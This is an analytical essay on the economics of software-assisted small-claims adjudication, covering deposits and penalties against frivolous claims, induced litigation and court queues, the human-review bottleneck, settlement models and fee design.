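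An adjudicator that checked citations automatically would catch invented cases cheaply. Fake photographs are harder to catch because the software usually has nothing to compare them with. If a fake costs a few cents to make and the only penalty for getting caught is being denied a $30 refund, it is worth trying even if the software detects 95% of fakes.

### Deposits, penalties and limits on refiling

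A deposit that claimants forfeit if they lose would discourage worthless claims. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of winning $500 and pays $5 to file. The expected profit is $5, and a $10 deposit turns it into a loss. An honest claimant with an 80% chance of winning would forfeit only $2 of the deposit on average.

It would take a deposit of about $119 to deter claims with a 20% chance of winning. That deposit would cost the honest claimant $24 on average and exclude anyone who didn't have $119 to spare. The British employment tribunal fees worked somewhat like deposits, since a losing employer was supposed to refund them, and they deterred many people with good small claims. A forum that held the money itself could at least guarantee that winners got it back.

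Claimants who withdraw would also have to lose their deposits, or the deposit would not deter people who never intend to reach a decision. But about 21% of the consumer mass arbitration cases that reached the individual stage and closed in 2025 ended in withdrawal, and some of those claimants may have learned that they were wrong. Losing the deposit for withdrawing would give them a reason to continue their cases.

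Making the loser pay the winner's costs goes further. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, it eliminates nuisance claims because a respondent who defends successfully recovers the cost of the defence and so has no reason to pay to settle. This works only if the claimant can pay, and loser-pays rules also deter cautious people with good claims.

Judges have often been reluctant to use penalties. Rasmusen describes an American judge whom an appeals court required to punish a frivolous suit. The respondent's legal fees were $58,550, but the judge reduced the penalty to $1,000. The Association's arbitrators can make a claimant pay the fees for a claim that is patently frivolous or meant to harass, but they seldom have the chance because fewer than 1% of consumer mass arbitration cases end in an award. If cheap software decided every claim, it could penalize every one it found frivolous or harassing,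 including any it misjudged.

Random audits would need large fines to deter small frauds. If the operator closely checks 5% of claims and always detects a fake, a person faking a $30 refund claim keeps the money 95% of the time. The fine must exceed $570 to make that unprofitable. If each audit cost $40, the average cost would be an affordable $2 per claim. But if auditors wrongly condemned one in 100 of the honest claimants they checked, a forum with a million honest claims a year would fine 500 innocent people annually.

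Requiring proof of identity and of the underlying transaction would be less harsh. The Seventh Circuit noted that no Samsung claimant had submitted a sworn statement or anything else linking them to a purchase. Providing a receipt or an account number would take most real customers a few minutes, though people who bought a phone second-hand or lost the receipt would need another way to prove their purchase.

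The obvious way to prevent repeated attempts is to limit refiling, as courts already do by barring people from bringing the same claim again after a final decision. A forum for self-represented litigants would need to let them correct mistakes, as the Association did for the claimants against Samsung, without giving them another chance to win through a random error. One solution is to allow a second filing only with new evidence and send it to a human.

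Rosenberg and Shavell have also proposed letting a respondent bar settlement in advance, so that a claimant could get money only by winning. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objects that this would block legitimate suits. For example, the claimant with the $300 claim in the table would never spend $5,000 on a decision and so depends on a settlement. If a decision cost $10, that claimant could get one, and the proposal would do much less harm.

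An operator could instead keep the adjudicator's methods secret. That would slow down gaming, but a bulk filer could still work out how it decides from thousands of results. A person with only one claim couldn't do this, so they would find it harder to know whether to file or what settlement to accept.

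## Would the extra cases fill the extra capacity?

Extra cases would probably fill part of the extra capacity, because some people who now avoid a slow court would use a fast one. The number of new cases would depend on how strongly delay now deters people from filing. Some of those cases would need a decision rather than settling, and how many did would depend on how well the parties could predict the outcome.

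Guthrie and George (2004), in *Induced Litigation*, imagine a court that receives 1,100 cases a year and has ten judges who decide 100 each. If the number of new cases stayed the same, two more judges would clear the backlog of 100 cases and then have time to spare. But they compare courts to roads, where a new lane often attracts more drivers.

### Why queues come back

The economist George Priest made this argument in 1989. According to *Backlogs and Litigation Rates* (Bielen, Peeters and colleagues, 2017), he reasoned that delay makes a future award worth less today, so fewer people file and more of those who do file settle. When a court speeds up, some of these disputes return, and delay grows again until it reaches what Priest called a congestion equilibrium.

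Delay encourages settlement partly by reducing what a disagreement is worth today. Suppose a builder and a client disagree by 45 percentage points about the odds on a $10,000 claim, and a decision would cost them $4,000 in total, payable now. If the award would be immediate, the disagreement is worth $4,500, more than the cost of a decision, so they don't settle. If the award is two years away and both value a dollar then at 64 cents today, the disagreement is worth only $2,880, so they settle.

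The more people the delay was deterring from filing, the more of it will return after a court adds capacity. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year, with a 20-month wait, and then gets enough staff to decide 1,200.

| People each month of waiting puts off | Cases a year if there were no wait | New wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | none |
| 50 | 2,000 | 16 months |
| 200 | 5,000 | 19 months |

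The court decides 200 more cases a year in every row, so the extra staff are useful even if the queue hardly shrinks. The same process weakens attempts to reduce demand. For example, a higher fee deters some people, but the shorter queue then attracts others.

### Do faster courts attract more cases?

Two studies found that courts could cut delay without an immediate rebound. Spurr (1997), in *The Duration of Litigation*, found some evidence that cases settled sooner in a Michigan court where a judge stepped in early and set a timetable for each case. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) reports that a delay-reduction programme shortened the time to both settlement and verdict, with no evidence that more cases went to trial. That counts against Priest's prediction about settlement, at least over the period of the data, but filings could still have risen while the trial rate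 stayed stable.

Bielen and colleagues studied filings directly, using data from 36 European countries for every second year from 2006 to 2012. Countries with more pending cases per judge also had more new cases per person. This doesn't refute Priest, because more new cases also create larger backlogs. After adjusting for judges' productivity, national income and other differences, the researchers found that backlogs reduced filings only in the most litigious countries, and only where the courts were fairly independent.

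These results support Priest's theory only modestly, because the researchers had at most four observations per country and no usable data on legal costs or alternatives to court. In British Columbia, small claims kept rising even as the tribunal's waits nearly doubled, so delay can be a weak deterrent. If a forum becomes faster, some of its queue will probably return, but the evidence doesn't show that all of it would.

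### When software decides but people still review

Software could remove the limit on how many decisions a forum can draft. Cases might then queue at the next stage that needs a person.

Suppose an arbitrator works 1,000 hours a year and can decide 200 cases at five hours each. If software does most of the work and the arbitrator's review takes one hour, the arbitrator can handle 1,000. If 1,500 people file, either a backlog builds up or the arbitrator cuts each review to 40 minutes. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, expect judges to face this choice between taking longer and delegating more. Abramowicz, in *Law's Cost Disease*, also thinks judges' time could remain a bottleneck, because judges may want to be sure they understand and agree with what the AI writes for them.

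Appeals would grow too. People asked a court to review about 2% of the British Columbia tribunal's final decisions in 2024/25. At that rate, 100,000 automated decisions would lead to about 2,000 court cases. Losers might also challenge decisions made by software more often than those made by a person.

Enforcement matters most to a claimant who is waiting for money. Suppose a decision takes 12 months and collecting the award takes another six. Software cuts the first stage to a week, but three times as many winners now need the same enforcement officers, so collection takes 15 months. The total wait falls from 18 months to about 15. Priest's argument applies to this total wait, so a forum that advertises decisions within a week may attract fewer claims than it expects once people learn how long payment takes.

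### From grievances to decisions

The number of decisions equals the number of grievances, times the share that people file, times the share of filed claims that don't settle. The table calculates this for $10,000 claims using Bebchuk's model of settlement. Each decision costs the two parties a total of $3,000 in the first row and $400 in the others. The uncertainty column shows the width of the range in which the claimant's chance of winning might lie. The numbers of grievances and filings are invented.

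| Situation | Uncertainty | Grievances | Filed | Share of claims decided | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive decisions | 40 points | 100 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Cheap decisions | 40 points | 100 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Cheap, half the grievances | 40 points | 50 | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Cheap, half the uncertainty | 20 points | 100 | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Cheap and very predictable | 5.3 points | 100 | 60 | 25% | 15 |
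| Cheap, very predictable, half the grievances | 5.3 points | 50 | 30 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Cheap and almost certain | 4.2 points | 100 | 60 | 5% | 3 |

Cheap decisions alone increase the number of claims needing a decision almost elevenfold, because three times as many people file and the share of claims that need a decision more than triples. Halving the parties' uncertainty about the odds barely reduces that number. It falls below its starting level only when the parties can predict the odds almost exactly. If uncertainty stayed at 40 points, grievances would have to fall by more than 90% to bring the number down that far.

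The second row probably exaggerates the increase, because many of the new claims would be small. If the 40 extra claims were for $1,000 each, all of them would settle, leaving 18 decisions instead of 54. But the model assumes that respondents take part. Those who never answered would add default decisions, even if the outcome was predictable.

Abramowicz used a different model, in which each side gets an imperfect signal of how strong the case is. At the original cost, 6.2% of disputes were litigated. Halving the cost of each case multiplied that share by 2.3, so total spending on litigation rose by about 15%. With other assumptions about how often respondents were liable and how well the parties judged their cases, the multiple ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. Abramowicz doesn't claim to know which assumptions are realistic.

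Arbel calls a doubling of litigation "not implausible". Curl and colleagues describe Arbel's estimate as a two- to fivefold increase, but Arbel mentions a fivefold increase only as a possibility to budget for, and expects that most of the potential claims will never become lawsuits. So far, AI drafting has raised the federal civil caseload by about 8% at most, but it has made only the paperwork cheaper.

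### Would people behave better?

If people could easily enforce small claims, companies and landlords might give them fewer reasons to complain. Arbel suggests this could offset some of the growth in litigation.

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a $300 deposit and has to repay it only if the tenant claims and wins. If 5% of tenants do, keeping a deposit costs the landlord $15 on average. If 60% do, it costs $180, which still leaves a profit of $120. Repayment alone is therefore not enough of a deterrent unless almost every tenant claims. The law could add a penalty, but to remove the profit, the total payment would have to be $500 if 60% of tenants claim and win, and $6,000 if only 5% do.

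Abramowicz points out that legislators sometimes set high penalties because they expect few people to enforce the law, as with the fixed damages available in American copyright cases. Those penalties could become excessive if filing claims became cheap. A landlord who risked paying $6,000 for each mistake might return deposits even to tenants who had wrecked the flat.

Evidence on deterrence is mixed, and none of it comes from automated forums. Some American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the other driver. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), estimated that these laws increased road deaths, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit had made people drive more carefully. But David Loughran's 2001 study for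 RAND found no clear effect on accidents. A landlord or a shop might respond more strongly to the threat of a claim than drivers do, because drivers also have their own safety at stake and insurance that pays most claims.

Arbitration over American medical bills is a discouraging example, because the number of disputes kept rising even though insurers kept losing. The threat of a claim also won't prevent the many other grievances that come from honest disagreements or from people who have no money.

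### Clearer contracts, or longer ones

AI could also change how many disputes arise by affecting how complete contracts are. Thompson argues that cheaper drafting encourages fuller contracts, while cheaper litigation discourages them.

Suppose a clause about late changes to a building project would prevent a dispute that has a 2% chance of happening. If the dispute would cost $4,000, the clause saves $80 on average, so it is worth paying a lawyer $50 to write it. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to $10 and the cost of the dispute to $400, the clause saves only $8, and the parties leave it out. If AI cuts the cost of the dispute only to $1,000, the clause saves $20, and they include it.

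Thompson expects contracts to become more complete, and disputes less common, in fields such as infrastructure and commercial property, where almost any gap could be expensive. He expects the opposite for mass-produced consumer goods. Accident claims should increase because strangers who collide have no contract to improve, though this doesn't account for the possibility that people will take more care.

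Cheaper drafting may also make contracts longer without making them clearer. Curl and colleagues report that American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, and became harder to read. The extra pages may deal with real risks, but they also give the parties more clauses to argue about.

### Are more claims a good thing?

Shavell's *The Fundamental Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997) explains why people may sue too much or too little. Claimants compare their own costs with what they expect to get. They ignore the costs they impose on the respondent and the court, which leads to too many claims. They also ignore the benefit to others when the threat of a claim makes respondents more careful, which leads to too few.

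For example, suppose a company has already taken every sensible precaution, but the law still makes it pay for accidents. A customer spends $1,000 to claim $10,000, while the company spends $2,000 and the court $1,000. The customer gains, but the claim costs $4,000 in total and only moves money from one party to the other, without preventing any accidents.

Now suppose a landlord could pay $20 for a safety check that would cut the chance of $300 of damage to a tenant's belongings from 20% to 2%. The check would prevent an average of $54 of damage per flat. But if suing costs the tenant $400, no tenant will sue, so the landlord skips the check. If tenants did sue, the landlord would pay for the check, and only 2% of tenants would have a claim. Even if each claim cost everyone involved a total of $800, the average would be $16 per flat. Society would be $18 better off per flat, even though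 each tenant who sued would lose money by doing so.

If a claim cost everyone only $50 in total, tenants would sue and the gain would rise to $33 per flat. The pointless claim against the careful company would waste $50 instead of $4,000, so it would take 80 times as many such claims to waste the same amount. Cheaper decisions therefore help with both of Shavell's problems if they are accurate. If the software often blamed careful people, they would spend money on useless precautions or stop doing useful things.

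The kind of claims that arrive matters more than the number. Arbel notes that the effort of filing now deters professional debt buyers from suing over debts below $500, and often over debts below $1,000. A cheap forum could attract these claims as easily as tenants' claims for their deposits.

Guthrie and George describe a long-running disagreement between scholars who want courts to meet more of the hidden demand and scholars who think society is already too litigious. They propose expanding both courts and less formal ways of resolving disputes, so that people with good claims can pursue them without always needing a judge.

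### What courts could do

Arbel wants courts to adopt AI before the extra cases arrive. Otherwise, he warns, judges will protect their time by making cases harder to bring or win, as they have in the past. For example, when the US Supreme Court required complaints to set out more convincing facts, the change mainly affected self-represented people. AI could also make such barriers less effective, since it can turn a vague grievance into a polished complaint.

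The tools Arbel has in mind would mostly help human judges work faster. They could summarise each filing or find the passage that answers a judge's question, and the judge would check anything important against the original document. According to Priest's theory, faster courts would attract more cases. Arbel partly wants that to happen, because many people with good claims now get no help.

Abramowicz thinks courts should also reconsider rules that exist because legal work is expensive. American judges already limit the documents that parties must hand over if finding them would cost too much for the size of the case. As searching gets cheaper, judges can require parties to hand over more without any change in the law. The role of cost is less obvious in other rules. For example, courts generally enforce the small print in consumer contracts, partly because judging whether each term is fair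 would take so much litigation. Abramowicz suggests that judges say openly when cost is a reason for their decision, so that later judges can decide differently if costs fall.

Curl and colleagues are less optimistic that costs will fall. They distinguish legal work, such as writing a brief, from the outcome a client wants, such as winning. If both sides use AI to write twice as much, neither gains an advantage, and each has twice as much to read. They give the example of digital documents, which are easier to search than paper but also far more numerous. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

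This argument is strongest in large lawsuits, where each side can make work for the other. It applies less to a forum that limits both sides to ten pages and a few exhibits. Arbel considers word limits crude, but AI makes them easier to meet because it can shorten a long story for someone who can't afford an editor.

Curl and colleagues also suggest that judges appoint neutral experts, so that the parties don't each hire their own, and that governments pay for more judges. Arbel doubts that enough money is available. Even moving all American spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their budget by only about 30%. Curl and colleagues reply that taxes on legal services or on investors in lawsuits could raise more.

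One proposal is to keep human judges but offer AI arbitration to people who freely choose it. This would reduce the courts' workload somewhat and let researchers compare the two systems. People who choose AI may have simpler disputes, though, so a fair comparison would need to randomly assign some of the parties willing to use AI to a human judge instead.

### Who should pay for a decision?

If a forum charges too little to cover the cost of its human reviewers, a queue will limit demand rather than the price. This is wasteful because waiting costs claimants money without raising any for the forum, whereas a fee could pay for more reviewers.

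The table compares four ways to charge for a decision. It shows how much each of three claimants would gain on average by filing, if preparing the claim takes effort worth $10 and nobody settles.

| Charge | $300 claim, 80% chance | $50 claim, 80% chance | $300 claim, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $230 | $30 | $5 |
| $60 from every claimant | $170 | −$30 | −$55 |
| 10% of the amount claimed | $200 | $25 | −$25 |
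| $60 from whoever loses | $218 | $18 | −$52 |

Free access lets in even people with almost no chance of winning. The flat fee deters them, but it also deters people with strong $50 claims. Charging a percentage or making the loser pay separates strong claims from weak ones much better. With a percentage, people also can't save money by exaggerating their losses, but large claims would be expensive unless the forum capped the fee.

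Making the loser pay works only if losers actually pay. Suppose the claimant must pay the $60 first and recover it from the respondent, who has only an even chance of paying anything. The person with the strong $50 claim would expect to lose $26 and wouldn't file. The forum could avoid this by refunding winners itself and collecting from respondents later, but it would have to absorb the bad debts.

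Refunding the fee can make many more people settle. Suppose each of many $300 claims has a 30% to 70% chance of winning, and a decision would cost the parties $40 in total, apart from the forum's fee. If the claimant has paid a nonrefundable $60 fee, 67% of the disputes reach a decision in Bebchuk's model. If the forum refunds the fee when the parties settle, settling saves $100 instead of $40, and only 17% of the disputes reach a decision.

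A refund would therefore leave human reviewers with about a quarter as many cases, without making a claim more expensive for someone who settles. But the forum would lose the fee on every settled claim, so taxpayers or the remaining users would have to cover the cost of handling those claims. People who can't afford to pay $60 upfront would still need a waiver.
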